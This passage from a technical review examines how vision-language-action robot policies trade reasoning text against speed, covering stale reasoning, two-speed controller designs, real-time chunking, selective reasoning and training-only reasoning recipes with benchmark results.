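However, success fell on LIBERO-Object, where the tasks differ mainly in which item the arm has to put in a basket. Duan and colleagues note that traces in simulation can contain misplaced boxes, missed objects and wrong labels, because the underlying models learned from real photographs. Such mistakes would matter most where success depends on choosing the right object, and Fast ECoT passes them on to the next step as context.

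On the physical robot, the difference between 64% and 70% is 11 attempts out of 180 and could be chance, but the results suggest that the asynchronous variant did no great harm. The five-step shortcut did much worse, with 47.8% success at 4,327 ms per step. It had seemed harmless in the small test by Zawalski and colleagues, but a loss of 16 points over 180 trials is hard to attribute to chance. The age of the text may explain the loss. After four more steps at more than four seconds each, the robot was acting on a plan about 17 seconds old. In the parallel variant, the text is only one step old, or about two and a half seconds.

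The same experiment tested a quantized version of the original policy, which stores the model's weights at lower precision. It took 2,437 ms per step and succeeded in 62.2% of trials, about the same as the parallel variant. Quantization doesn't change the order of reasoning and action, so each action is still based on reasoning about the current scene. An engineer who needs only a twofold speed-up can therefore get it without relying on outdated reasoning.

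### What the action-faithfulness score measures

Duan and colleagues also tested whether the policy's actions still depended on its text. They took a complete trace that ended in an action A, then made the model produce an action after only the first i parts. The action-faithfulness score is the distance between the two:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

This is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all the dimensions of the action. Suppose the robot with the mug would move down by 2 units after reading only the task and the plan, but would stay still after reading the full trace, including the part about the hand. If nothing else differs, the score is 2, which means the later parts of the trace changed the action. A score of zero would mean they had no effect on it.

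The score measures how far the remaining text moves the action, but not in which direction. A robot that speeds up after writing "Stop" can score as high as one that halts. Text can also have a large effect on an action even when its meaning has no influence, as it did in the driving model ORION. The score also doesn't measure whether the trace is true.

Cutting a trace short may itself disturb the action. The score was notably low when the model had written no reasoning, meaning that the action at that point was close to the final one. If the score measured only the influence of the missing text, it should have been high there, since all the reasoning was still missing. The researchers think it was low because they started from OpenVLA, which acts without reasoning. The larger distances later in the trace may then arise partly because a half-finished trace is an unfamiliar input.

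Over 1,000 steps in LIBERO, the parallel variant scored about the same as the original for most parts of the trace. It scored slightly lower when the model had to act before writing the list of visible objects. The researchers suggest that this list is more likely to be an after-the-fact account because it changes often and because of the one-step delay. The asynchronous variant generally scored lower, which they attribute to the longer gap between text and action.

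The paper nevertheless concludes that Fast ECoT is up to 7.5 times as fast "while maintaining task performance and interpretability". That speedup comes from the asynchronous variant, while the evidence for unchanged faithfulness comes mainly from the parallel variant, which is only a little over twice as fast as the original. People can still read the whole trace in both variants, but by the paper's own measure, the text influences the action less in the asynchronous one.

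### Checking a draft against the current scene

Speculative decoding can generate text faster without making it stale. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the full model checks them in a single pass. The full model keeps the tokens before the first one it would not have chosen, adds one of its own, and the process repeats. If the full model always picks its most likely token, the text is identical to what it would have generated alone.

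Dinh, Khan and Salim (2026) applied speculative decoding to Alpamayo R1 in *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*. Their draft model gives more weight to the car's recent path and the words generated so far, because much of the text is routine. The full model reads the camera images and checks every token before the car's new path is computed from the finished text, so a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road can still change both the text and the path.

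With the better of two draft models, each round produced about seven tokens on average. The researchers calculated a speed-up of around four times from this average and separate measurements of how long each model takes to run, but they did not time the complete system. Alpamayo R1 generates 34 tokens per second and about 17 per trace, so a fourfold speed-up would reduce its reasoning time from about half a second to an eighth of a second.

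The gain depends on how predictable the text is. The full model accepted about 80% of the draft's tokens in openings such as "the car is", but only about half around verbs such as "slowing" or "yielding", which state the decision. An unusual scene will probably cause more rejections and slow generation. In the worst case, each round yields a single token, and the car waits longer than it would without a draft model. Dinh and colleagues tested only very short traces and leave open whether the method works for texts over 500 tokens.

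Robot plans have a low update ratio, so the plan from the previous step could also serve as a draft. The full model could check it against the new image in one pass, keep what still holds and rewrite the rest before computing the action. This would save much of the time spent generating unchanged text, and the action would still be based on a current trace. Neither Fast ECoT nor the driving study tried this.

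Most speculative decoding for robots, including *HeiSD* (2026) and *WA-SpecDec* (2026), drafts action tokens rather than reasoning. Many of these methods accept a proposed token if it is close enough to the one the full model would choose, since neighboring tokens stand for almost the same movement. Reasoning text can't be checked this loosely, because a small change such as "left" for "right" can reverse an instruction. *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (2026) points out that drafting actions far ahead is also difficult, because what the robot sees later depends on what it does first, and the full model can't check future actions against images that don't exist yet. A reasoning trace about the current image avoids this problem because that image is already available.

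### Old internal vectors

Other systems cache the vectors that the backbone computes from the image and instruction so that the action part of the model can reuse them. In *Guide, Think, Act* (2026), the cached vectors come from written reasoning. Most such systems involve no text, but they show more clearly how much using old information hurts performance.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Acting While Understanding* with UniVLA, a VLA without written reasoning, on the long tasks in LIBERO. It succeeded in 92.0% of attempts with fresh vectors, but only 85.2% when the action part simply reused old ones. Success recovered to 91.2% after the researchers gave the action part a record of the robot's latest movements and trained it on vectors up to about a second old. The training on old vectors contributed more than the record did.

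Fast ECoT does not include such training, so its policy must act on old text even though it learned only from text that matched the image. The policy does still use a fresh image when it generates an action. In Yan and colleagues' system, the action part receives visual information only through the cached vectors, which the backbone renews three to five times per second. Until the next renewal, the robot with the mug would have no visual information about the hand. Yan and colleagues warn that old vectors can mislead the controller when the scene changes quickly, and that a fixed renewal schedule is not always best.

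A system can also check its cache before using it. *SR-VLA* (2026) predicts the next input, computes the vectors ahead of time, and compares the prediction with the real image when it arrives. It then recomputes the entries with large errors or high risk. Without this check, the success rate was only 87.3%, even when the predictions were accurate.

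## Slow reasoning beside a fast controller, and reasoning only at chosen moments

A policy that reuses earlier reasoning text still has to run a large model for every movement. Even in Fast ECoT's asynchronous variant, the same network writes the reasoning trace and computes the action. A two-speed design splits these jobs between a large model and a smaller controller. The large model processes the scene a few times a second or less and stores its latest result. The controller uses that result to issue movements many times a second, without waiting for a new one.

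Developers often call the large part System 2 and the controller System 1, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for deliberate and intuitive thought. Many humanoid robots use some version of this arrangement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). In many of these systems, the controller also receives its own camera images. Unlike the action part in Yan and colleagues' system, it can therefore respond to a moving object while pursuing an older goal.

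### Two networks at two rates

Figure's *Helix* describes a VLA for the company's humanoid robots, with two parts that work together. System 2 is a vision-language model with seven billion parameters that runs seven to nine times a second. System 1 has 80 million parameters and sends 200 commands a second to the arms, fingers, head and torso.

1. System 2 takes the latest camera image, the position of the wrists and fingers, and a command in ordinary language.
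2. It condenses what matters for the task into a single vector and overwrites the previous vector in shared memory.
3. System 1 reads the newest vector together with its own, more recent image, and outputs a command.
4. System 1 repeats this every 5 ms, some 20 to 30 times, before the vector changes.

Each part has its own GPU on the robot. System 1 receives eight vector updates a second. If each update takes the full interval, System 1 works from a vector based on an image between 125 and 250 ms old. Figure trained System 1 with a matching time offset between the two parts' inputs to prepare it for this delay. This training probably matters a good deal, since training on old vectors did the most to restore success in Yan and colleagues' experiments.

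Suppose this robot is lowering the mug when the hand enters the drawer. System 1 receives an image of the hand almost immediately and can react to it if it was trained to. If only System 2 can recognize that a hand means the robot should stop, the reaction comes perhaps an eighth to a quarter of a second later. In both cases the robot reacts without producing any text, so an investigator would have the images, the vectors, the joint commands and one readable number, System 1's estimate of how much of the task is complete.

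### Words or vectors between the two parts

An observer would naturally inspect what the large model sends to the controller. In Helix, this is a vector whose content comes entirely from training on movement. Figure trained the large model, System 2, together with the controller, using errors in the robot's commands to adjust System 2 through the vector. This training did not require the vector to correspond to anything a person would write down.

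A year later, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presented a version that also controls the legs. It adds a third network, with ten million parameters, that runs a thousand times a second to keep the robot balanced. Figure does not state a size or rate for the new System 2, which now also puts the steps of long tasks in order and passes them down as "a sequence of semantic latents", again vectors. In Figure's demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 actions over four minutes. A planner that worked in words would have left a list of steps, but anyone who wanted Helix 02's plan would have to infer it from the movements or decode the vectors. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rates or number of attempts for this demonstration.

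Figure announced its newest version, Helix 2.5, in September 2026. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the company trained it from random starting values on its own dataset of human behavior, whereas Helix 02 had started from a pretrained vision-language model. In 30 homes that were new to the robot, it succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for an identical policy without that training. Any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. The figures come from the company and, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes, have not been independently peer-reviewed. They measure the value of the dataset, not the value of splitting the system in two.

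The change in starting point may still affect what people can see of the robot's reasoning. A pretrained vision-language model can already answer questions about an image, even if the robot never uses that ability. A network trained from scratch on behavior can do so only if its developers also train it on language.

In Google DeepMind's robots, the reasoning model and the VLA communicate in words. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans the steps of a task, has a VLA carry them out and tracks progress. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain that the reasoning model calls the VLA as a tool, much as a chatbot calls a search engine, and works out what comes next while the robot is still moving. They also tested it with a person steering the robot remotely in place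 of the VLA, which suggests that a human can follow its instructions. Neither announcement gives the models' sizes or rates.

An interface in words makes oversight easier. The log is a list of timed instructions, and a filter can read "lower the mug into the drawer" and block it before it reaches the arm. Google's new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests the reasoning model's related ability to refuse unsafe calls to the VLA and ask for human help when it is uncertain. If the VLA receives only the instruction from the reasoning model, then the reasoning model can affect the arm only through those words. Ordinary embodied chain-of-thought doesn't guarantee this, because the network that writes about the image also computes the action from it.

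The VLA also has cameras, however, and could do what the scene suggests regardless of the instruction. DeepThinkVLA behaved somewhat like this on tasks where the scene already determined the goal. An instruction also covers several seconds of movement. If the arm swerves on its way to the drawer, the log still contains only "lower the mug into the drawer", with no reason for the swerve. *DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Francis, 2025) reports that in this earlier version, the VLA itself generated reasoning steps before acting, while a separate reasoning model directed the whole task. Parada writes that version 2 lets robots "reason through every movement" but does not mention written steps from the VLA.

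The mug example is close to a case that Google tested. According to Hansen and Xu, ER 2 halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Because the model stops the robot by calling a safety tool, the log would record when it intervened. But when the model had to find the moment of a critical event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. It also sorted video frames into five levels of task progress and chose the right level 57.4% of the time, so a running commentary from it, though easy to read, would often be wrong about how far the robot had got.

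*LCB* and *RoboDual*, two designs surveyed in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation* (2025), each use a large model that passes vectors to the controller. In *LCB*, the large model also writes descriptions and prompts for the action, but its guidance reaches the controller through a special token with a learned vector. The written description may well agree with that vector, but an observer can't assume it does. *RoboDual* uses OpenVLA as its large model and passes only vectors.

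*MoTVLA* (2025) uses different modes for different types of request. If someone asks what is in the image, the model reasons slowly and answers in detail. If someone gives it a task, it switches to a fast mode that breaks the task into intermediate motions, and the action expert works from the vectors for those motions. A supervisor who asks about the drawer could therefore get a correct answer that mentions the hand, but that answer would come from a mode the robot doesn't use when it moves.

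### How fast the split is, and what it does for success

*Fast-in-Slow* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds both parts from one network, which makes it easier to see what the division contributes. It starts from a vision-language model based on a seven-billion-parameter language model with 32 blocks, or successive layers. The whole network serves as System 2, and its last two blocks also serve as System 1. System 2 takes an image and the instruction and passes vectors from an intermediate block to System 1. System 1 combines these with the current image, the state of the arm and a 3D map of points in the scene to generate the action.

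In *Fast-in-Slow*, System 2 runs once for every four runs of System 1. The two parts take turns on a single GPU because the researchers' hardware could not run them in parallel, so the controller has to wait at every fourth step. The system still produced 21.9 actions a second on an RTX 4090 when it predicted one action at a time. CogACT, another policy built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, produced 9.8 with both parts running at the same rate. The abstract of *Fast-in-Slow* gives 117.7 Hz, but that counts eight actions per call. For a robot that has to notice a hand, the more useful number is the rate of fresh decisions, which is about 15 a second after dividing by eight.

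On ten simulated tasks, Fast-in-Slow succeeded in 69% of attempts and CogACT in 61%. On two physical two-armed robots, Fast-in-Slow succeeded in 68% and 74% of attempts, compared with 59% and 61% for π0. The two-speed design can't explain all of Fast-in-Slow's advantage, because Fast-in-Slow also used 3D data in simulation, which CogACT does not normally receive, and Chen and colleagues found that each type of input to System 1 improved performance.

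They also varied how often System 2 ran. Success was highest when it ran once for every four System 1 steps, and lower when it ran at every step. The researchers attribute this to the richer stream of observations that System 1 receives, but System 1 also gets a fresh observation at every step when the rates are equal. Perhaps slightly old vectors make System 1 rely more on its own camera. Duan and colleagues found something similar in LIBERO, where success rose when the policy acted on text from the previous step. In both cases, somewhat outdated reasoning did not visibly reduce success in tasks where little changes unless the robot changes it.

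Fast-in-Slow can act without writing anything, but during training its System 2 also had to predict discrete actions or, in the later stage, written subtask plans. Without this extra objective, success fell from 69% to 62%. The full network can still generate language, so an engineer could have it write out a plan occasionally. The controller would not receive that plan as input, and the text would show only how the network can describe the scene.

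### Smooth motion while the model computes

Many VLAs have no small controller. The whole model computes each action chunk, and several control steps pass before the chunk is ready. Black and colleagues' real-time chunking keeps such a robot moving without a jerk when the new chunk arrives. The number of control steps lost to the computation is

d = ⌊δ / Δt⌋

where δ is the time the model needs and Δt is the length of one step. In an example from the paper, a chunk has 16 actions, d is 4, and the robot starts a new computation after every 5 actions.

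1. The model receives an image at step 0. The robot continues with its old chunk.
2. The new chunk will arrive too late for actions 0 to 3, so the method fixes them to the values that the robot is about to execute.
3. The old chunk also contains values for actions 4 to 10, which the robot can still change. The method pulls the new actions toward the old ones, strongly at first and then less and less.
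4. The last five actions lie beyond the end of the old chunk, and the model generates them freely.

The procedure resembles inpainting, in which software fills a hole in a photograph to match the surroundings. It works on models whose action expert refines random noise in rounds. In each round, the method estimates what the finished chunk will look like, measures how far that estimate departs from the old plan, and corrects the next round to reduce the difference. Developers can add it to an existing policy without retraining. The corrections raised the latency of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, from 76 to 97 ms. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* moves the adaptation into training to avoid this added latency.

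Black and colleagues ran 480 trials on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle, plugging in network cables and making a bed. They added delays of 100 and 200 ms. The delays did not reduce the amount of work completed per unit of time with real-time chunking, but steadily reduced it when the robot paused to compute. Averaging overlapping chunks made the arms swing so violently that they triggered the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking also finished sooner than pausing to compute even when the researchers subtracted the pauses, so it seems to have made fewer mistakes.

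The method keeps the arm moving without pauses, but the delay between seeing and acting remains. In the example with 16 actions, the image from step 0 cannot affect any action before action 4. If the hand enters the drawer just after that image, the model first receives an image of the hand at step 5, and the arm can respond at step 9. At 20 ms per step, the response takes between 80 and 180 ms, depending on when the hand appears. The response may also be weaker at first, because the method pulls the next few actions toward the old path into the drawer. A robot that pauses to compute would at least stand still during those four steps, while this one keeps lowering the mug.

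This hardly mattered in the trials on the physical robot, because candles, cables and bedding stay where they are until the robot moves them. The researchers also used twelve simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing. In those tasks, real-time chunking did better the fewer actions the robot executed between observations. Fresh observations evidently help more when objects move by themselves.

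Real-time chunking can't compensate for the delay caused by a long reasoning trace, but it can be useful in a two-speed system, where the reasoning can take as long as necessary and real-time chunking handles the controller's own delay. Black and colleagues regard the two approaches as independent, and note that a two-speed system limits the size of its controller and needs its own training procedure.

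### Letting the policy choose when to write

A policy can also save time by writing out its reasoning only when the situation calls for it. According to *OneTwoVLA* (2025), π0.5 writes a subtask before each action, but this reasoning is too simple to carry much information, and longer text at every step would slow the robot down. The OneTwoVLA model instead decides whether to write new reasoning each time it runs, by generating one of two special tokens. It bases this decision on the current images, the instruction, its most recent reasoning and the images from when it wrote that reasoning.

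- If it generates the token for reasoning, it writes a new text, which replaces the old one, and stores the current image beside it. Then it chooses again.
- If it generates the token for acting, it computes an action chunk from the current images, the state of the arm and the stored reasoning, and the robot executes the chunk.

The loop ends when the model writes "Task Finished". Because the model has both the old and new images, it can compare the scene it wrote about with the current one. *Act, Think or Abstain* reports that OneTwoVLA can also recover from its own errors during a task. It learned these abilities from synthesized examples of reasoning mixed into its training data. If those examples also determine when it pauses to write, it will tend to pause in situations similar to those where the examples contain text.

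*Act, Think or Abstain* uses a separate procedure, rather than the policy itself, to decide when to reason. The procedure estimates how complex the current task is and triggers reasoning only when the estimate is high enough, for example when the scene is partly unlike the training data. Developers can add it to a VLA without changing the model. A third option would be reinforcement learning that rewards success and penalizes the policy for each token. Such a policy would learn to write out its reasoning where doing so improves its success rate, which may not be where a supervisor would want an explanation.

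The gain in speed depends on how often the policy writes. If p is the share of calls with text, then, ignoring the short time needed for the choice itself,

average latency = T_action + p × T_reason

In LIBERO, Lu and colleagues measured 149 ms for the action path and 345 ms for the text. At those speeds, a policy that wrote text on one call in twenty would average about 166 ms per call, well within the 250 ms window. But each call with text would still take 494 ms, nearly twice the window. A low average can therefore hide the delays that matter most, because a well-trained policy writes when something has changed, which is also when a quick response is most useful. OneTwoVLA does not compute a new action while it writes, so the arm has to wait once its current chunk of actions has run out, although waiting is the right response when there is a hand in the drawer below it.

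The robot pauses only when the policy generates new reasoning text. Suppose the stored text describes an empty drawer, a hand then appears, and the policy generates the token for acting. The arm may stop because of the new image, or it may keep going. In either case, the log contains the old text, the "act" token and a movement. Perhaps the policy did not detect the hand, detected it but treated it as unimportant, or was never trained on an example in which a hand called for new reasoning. The log looks the same in all three cases, and the same as in the many harmless steps where nothing had changed.

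A policy that writes out its reasoning at every step can also be wrong about the drawer, but it leaves a written claim, such as "the drawer is empty", that an investigator can check against the image. A policy that reasons selectively writes the least at steps it mistakes for routine, which are the ones an accident investigator would most want to read about.

Developers could recover part of this record with little extra work. OneTwoVLA's choice is an ordinary token prediction, so the program can store the probability of each option. It can also store the complexity estimate from the separate procedure in *Act, Think or Abstain*. Developers could use these numbers to distinguish steps where the policy nearly stopped to reason from steps where it was confident, but not to learn what it would have written. They could also run the stored image through the model afterward and force it to write,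 but the new text may differ from whatever led to the original action.

An operator could also require a reasoning trace at fixed intervals or whenever a separate detector finds a person in view. At five calls a second, a trace on every twentieth call would give a reader a new description about every four seconds. A hand can enter and leave a drawer in less time than that, so the detector would be the better trigger, provided it works independently of the policy that failed to detect the hand.

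## Training on reasoning and acting without it

A policy that generates reasoning text only at chosen moments still delays the arm each time it does so. Developers can remove these delays by using the reasoning text only in training. With this training-only reasoning, a policy runs as fast as one that never learned to reason in words. Whether it keeps the higher success rate gained from reasoning depends on why the text helped.

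Chen and colleagues studied that question in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*. Several of them had worked on the original embodied chain-of-thought policy, and they kept its scheme of plans, subtasks, movements and object locations.

### Three explanations and five recipes

One explanation is that learning to write the text improves the model's representations, the internal vectors in which it encodes its input. To write that the mug is above the drawer, the model has to encode where both objects are, and it can use the same vectors to choose an action. If so, training on the text should be enough, and the robot would gain little from writing it at every step.

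A second explanation is that the text makes learning easier. Turning "move right" into a motor command is simpler than turning a camera image into one. A model trained with the text can learn this simpler step first and then the whole problem, instead of memorizing solutions. If so, developers could remove the text after training.

The third is computation. A network does a fixed amount of computation per token, so generating a few hundred tokens before the action lets it do much more. If only the amount of computation matters, meaningless tokens should help as much as sentences.

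Chen and colleagues designed five recipes to separate these explanations.

- Reasoning pre-training: the model first learns only to write the reasoning, then learns only to act.
- Reasoning co-training: the model learns both at once but in separate examples, half of them with text and half with actions.
- Reasoning dropout: each example contains text followed by an action, but the program removes a random number of the reasoning parts, sometimes all of them. The model therefore also learns to act without text.
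- Reasoning scaffolding: this works like dropout, except that training does not penalize errors in the text. The model learns to use the text as context but not to write it.
- Thinking tokens: in place of the reasoning, the model receives between 50 and 350 copies of a period.

The first three methods test whether the benefit comes from better representations, scaffolding tests whether it comes from an easier learning path, and thinking tokens test whether it comes from extra computation. None of the resulting policies has to write reasoning while running on the robot. Chen and colleagues compared these policies with one that always writes its full reasoning and one that never learned to reason.

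The simulated tests used a model with one billion parameters and LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks. The policies were trained on 3,917 demonstrations and tested in three versions of the tasks: the normal one, one where the objects could start in a wider area, and one that also added one or two unrelated objects. Each policy made 13,500 attempts. The two most successful recipes were then used to train the larger OpenVLA model on the Bridge recordings, and each policy made 111 attempts on a physical WidowX arm.

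| Recipe | Average success in LIBERO-90 | Success on the physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning, written at every step | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Dropout | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Pre-training | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Scaffolding | 70.3% | not tested |
| Co-training | 69.3% | not tested |
| No reasoning | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Thinking tokens | 63.4% to 63.9% | not tested |

The standard errors are about 0.4 points in simulation and 4.0 to 4.7 points on the physical arm. They account only for the limited number of attempts, so results from a second training run with the same recipe could differ by more.

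### What the simulated results support

On LIBERO-90, dropout kept 9.0 of the 9.2 points that full reasoning added. Having the dropout policy write out its reasoning again made no real difference. In the version with unrelated objects, the dropout policy scored 69.1%, slightly above the 68.2% for the policy that always wrote its reasoning.

Scaffolding, which gives the model text to draw on when predicting an action but does not teach it to write that text, added 2.9 points. Co-training, which teaches the model to write the text but never puts text and action in the same example, added 1.9. Dropout teaches the model to write the text and also pairs it with actions, and it added nearly twice as much as the other two combined. The model apparently benefits most from learning to produce the information and act on it together.

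Pre-training uses the same separate examples as co-training, yet it added 5.4 points. Chen and colleagues suspect that a co-trained model settles early on a poor mapping from images to actions, using parameters that have little to do with its reasoning. After pre-training, all the parameters already encode what the reasoning requires, so the model has to base its actions on that. Pre-training also involved 100,000 additional training steps, which could account for some of the gain. But some policies did almost as well after 100,000 steps as after 200,000, so the extra steps alone probably don't explain it.

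The thinking tokens, a row of periods, lowered success by about four points. This counts against the idea that reasoning helps simply by adding computation. Writing down an intermediate conclusion could still help a robot act, because the model feeds its own words back in and can build on them, whereas a period is the same whatever the model has computed so far. Chen and colleagues note this difference and say it is unclear how much it matters for robots.

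### Which failures return without the text

On the physical arm, dropout kept only about 10 of the 27 points that full reasoning added, while pre-training kept about 19. With 111 attempts per policy, chance is unlikely to explain the advantage of full reasoning over dropout or of pre-training over no reasoning. Chance could explain the difference between dropout and no reasoning, or between pre-training and dropout.

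Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast with LIBERO-90 to the variety of the tasks. Within each of LIBERO-90's 90 tasks, the plan, subtasks and object names hardly vary. The model can learn this text completely during training, so generating it again when the robot acts adds nothing. The Bridge recordings cover thousands of tasks, and the tests on the arm included objects that were not in the recordings, so the right text depends more on the scene in front of the robot.

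Without its text, the policy mostly failed by picking up the wrong object or hitting an obstacle. In two examples, the robot had to grasp an unfamiliar object. With text, it wrote a bounding box around the object before grasping it correctly. In a third, it had to lift something onto a raised platform. The arm moved high enough with text but ran into the platform and a pot without it. On tasks with raised targets, success was 58.3% with text, 25.0% with dropout and 8.3% for the policy that never learned reasoning.

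The dropout policy kept some of the full policy's abilities. It did at least as well at moving an object to the left or right of another, perhaps because the instructions in the Bridge data mention left and right so often. It also put a watermelon on a towel in 83.3% of attempts, compared with 66.7% for the full policy and none for the policy without reasoning. These figures are rough because there were only about nine attempts per group of tasks. The pre-trained policy never succeeded at reaching for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet, while the full policy succeeded two times out of three.

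The two tests differed in more than variety. The policies in LIBERO-90 were much smaller, and their training texts had exact object positions from the simulator. For the physical arm, Chen and colleagues ran the released embodied chain-of-thought model with the text off rather than training a new dropout policy. That model had learned to act without text only because many of its training examples happened to lack annotations. The 77.5% and 60.4% figures therefore seem to come from one network, run with and without the text. They are good evidence that writing the text helped that network on varied tasks, but a policy trained with deliberate dropout might do better than 60.4%.

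They recommend writing out the full reasoning where success matters most and the delay is acceptable. They recommend dropout for narrow sets of tasks, or where someone wants the option to turn the reasoning text on, and pre-training for varied tasks.

### Subtasks and plans as extra training material

Two other groups found that planning data helps even if the robot never writes a plan. The VLA π0.5 normally writes a subtask, such as "pick up the pillow", then computes its movements from the subtask and the images. *π0.5* (2025) reports an experiment that skipped the subtask and gave the original command, such as "clean the bedroom", directly to the part of the model that computes the movements. The training was unchanged and still included examples of subtasks.

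The researchers ran the robots in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were absent from the training data, with ten attempts at each of four tasks, and scored the share of steps completed. The full policy did best. The version that skipped the subtask came second, ahead of one where a human expert chose each subtask. A version that had never trained on subtasks did significantly worse. The researchers conclude that much of the benefit comes from having the subtasks in the training data. This result concerns labels of a few words, though, and skipping those saves much less time than skipping a 350-token trace.

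In *VLA-OS*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a family of policies that share one backbone but differ in how they plan. A planning head, a small network attached to the backbone, produces the plan as language, locations in the image, or a picture of the near future. In what they call implicit planning, the planning head is used only to train the backbone and does not run on the robot. In explicit planning, the planning head produces the plan first, and the action head takes the planning head's internal vectors as input. A policy without planning succeeded in 66.0% of attempts on LIBERO's long tasks.

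| Form of the plan | Planning only in training | Planning before each action |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Locations in the image | 71.0% | 52.5% |
| Future image | 72.5% | 67.5% |
| All three | 71.7% | 50.7% |

Every form of planning before acting lowered success, except predicting a future image. Gao and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors, since a plan can run to about 2,000 tokens and an action takes only about eight. Their action head also receives the image only through the vectors of the other parts, so it can do little to correct a mistaken plan. When they gave the plan to a separate network with its own view of the scene, most forms of planning helped, although planning in language alone still did slightly worse than no plan.

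Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite on the physical arm, where writing the text helped a great deal. Gao and colleagues used a small language model and only 500 demonstrations for these tasks, so their plans may have been worse. Whether a robot should write its reasoning before acting probably depends on how often the reasoning is right.

Planning in language during training added only 2 points, and these figures average the three best checkpoints of each policy. Other tests give broader support. Implicit planning with both language and future images raised success on all six benchmarks, including an increase from 28.5% to 35.4% on folding and straightening real cloth and rope. Pre-training the planning parts on LIBERO-90 added another 5.8 points on the long tasks. But when the researchers changed colors, lighting, camera positions and other conditions all at once, success was 6.2%,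 compared with 6.1% without planning. All the policies did so badly on this test that little can be concluded from it, but it provides no evidence that implicit planning helps in unfamiliar conditions.

### Larger models with a switch or a mask

Two models from June 2026 apply training-only reasoning at a much larger scale. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) introduces one of them, ERVLA, and annotates 978,743 robot recordings, about 2,600 hours. During training, a switch in the prompt sets whether the model writes reasoning for that example. The switch is normally off when the model runs on the robot.

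The researchers drop the text at random during training so that the model learns to act without it, and because automatically generated annotations contain errors. A detector may draw a box in slightly different places on two nearly identical images, and a model trained to reproduce both boxes learns something inconsistent. The researchers call this "CoT contamination" and find that dropout reduces it.

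They also tested which parts of the reasoning help, using policies that wrote the text before acting. On VLABench, a simulated benchmark that tests both movement and understanding of instructions, a policy without reasoning succeeded in 19.0% of attempts. Adding a description of the next movement raised this by 4.1 points, and adding the gripper's path in the image raised it by 4.8. Adding only the goal, the plan, the subtask or the justification lowered it by 0.6 to 1.2 points. Adding all the parts together raised it by 8.2 points. Zawalski and colleagues had likewise found that a plan and subtask without locations or movements gave only a small gain.

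This result is awkward for a supervisor because the parts of the reasoning that helped most describe where the arm will go, while a plan or a justification is more likely to explain why. A developer who keeps only what raises the success rate might train the robot with the mug on "move down" and leave out "the drawer is open and empty". The policy's text would then explain little, even when switched on.

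ERVLA reached 86.9% on LIBERO-Plus after training on ordinary LIBERO data, and 53.2% on VLABench. DeepThinkVLA, which writes out its reasoning, reached about 79% on LIBERO-Plus in tests by Karnik and colleagues. The two models also differ in backbone and training data, and ERVLA has an additional training signal that teaches its backbone to predict actions directly. The comparison therefore shows that a policy can do well without writing out its reasoning, but not how much of ERVLA's success comes from the reasoning text in its training.

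ZR-0, a 2.6-billion-parameter model from *Training Vision-Language-Action Models with Dense Embodied Chain-of-Thought Supervision* (2026), separates text and action more strictly. Its developers trained it on about 60 million images from many types of robot, nearly all annotated. They reason that robots with different joints need different motor commands but can share a description of the scene, the progress so far and the remaining steps. Learning to write that description should help the backbone represent different robots in a common way.

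ZR-0's action expert can read the vectors for the images and the instruction but not those for the reasoning text, because of an attention mask, a rule about which inputs each part of a network may read. The backbone processes the images and the instruction before it writes anything, so the text can't change what the action expert receives. The model can therefore skip the text, as the paper states, "without any performance loss". The text affects the robot only through training, when learning to write it changes the backbone's parameters.

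ZR-0 takes about 90 ms to compute an action chunk on an A6000, a workstation graphics card. It succeeded in 97.8% of attempts on the four standard LIBERO suites, compared with 97.0% for DeepThinkVLA. But a policy without reasoning has done even better on these suites, so we can't tell from these results whether the reasoning text helped. The annotations end with a coded version of the robot's actions, so some of any benefit could come from learning to predict those codes rather than the descriptions and plans.

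### Matching movements to the meaning of a text

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Without Inference Cost*, use reasoning text without teaching the policy to write. Their method, Latent Semantic Scaffolding, adds a five-step training stage to a policy that has already learned from recordings of human hands.

1. Gemini watches each recording of a person turning a bottle upright and divides it into phases, such as approach, grip, rotate and withdraw. For each phase it writes a sentence about the physical cause of what happens.
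2. A text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning.
3. The policy produces 16 internal vectors, called action tokens, each of which stands for a short stretch of movement.
4. A small additional network, the projection head, converts each action token into a vector of the same kind as the text embeddings.
5. Training adjusts the policy so that each converted vector points in nearly the same direction as the embedding for its phase.

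The quantity that training minimizes is

L = L_flow + 0.1 × average of [ 1 − cos( g(zᵢ), e_p(i) ) ]

L_flow is the ordinary error in the predicted movements, zᵢ is an action token, g is the projection head and e_p(i) is the embedding for the phase that contains token i. The second term is zero when the two vectors point the same way, because their cosine is then 1. The small weight of 0.1 keeps the match with the text from overriding the accuracy of the movements. After this stage, the developers discard the projection head and train the policy on robot data as usual. The policy runs exactly as fast as it would have if trained without the text.

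Li and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, with 100 attempts at each. Only the first task matched the human recordings. They also tried a simpler version that averages the 16 tokens and matches the average to one embedding for the whole recording.

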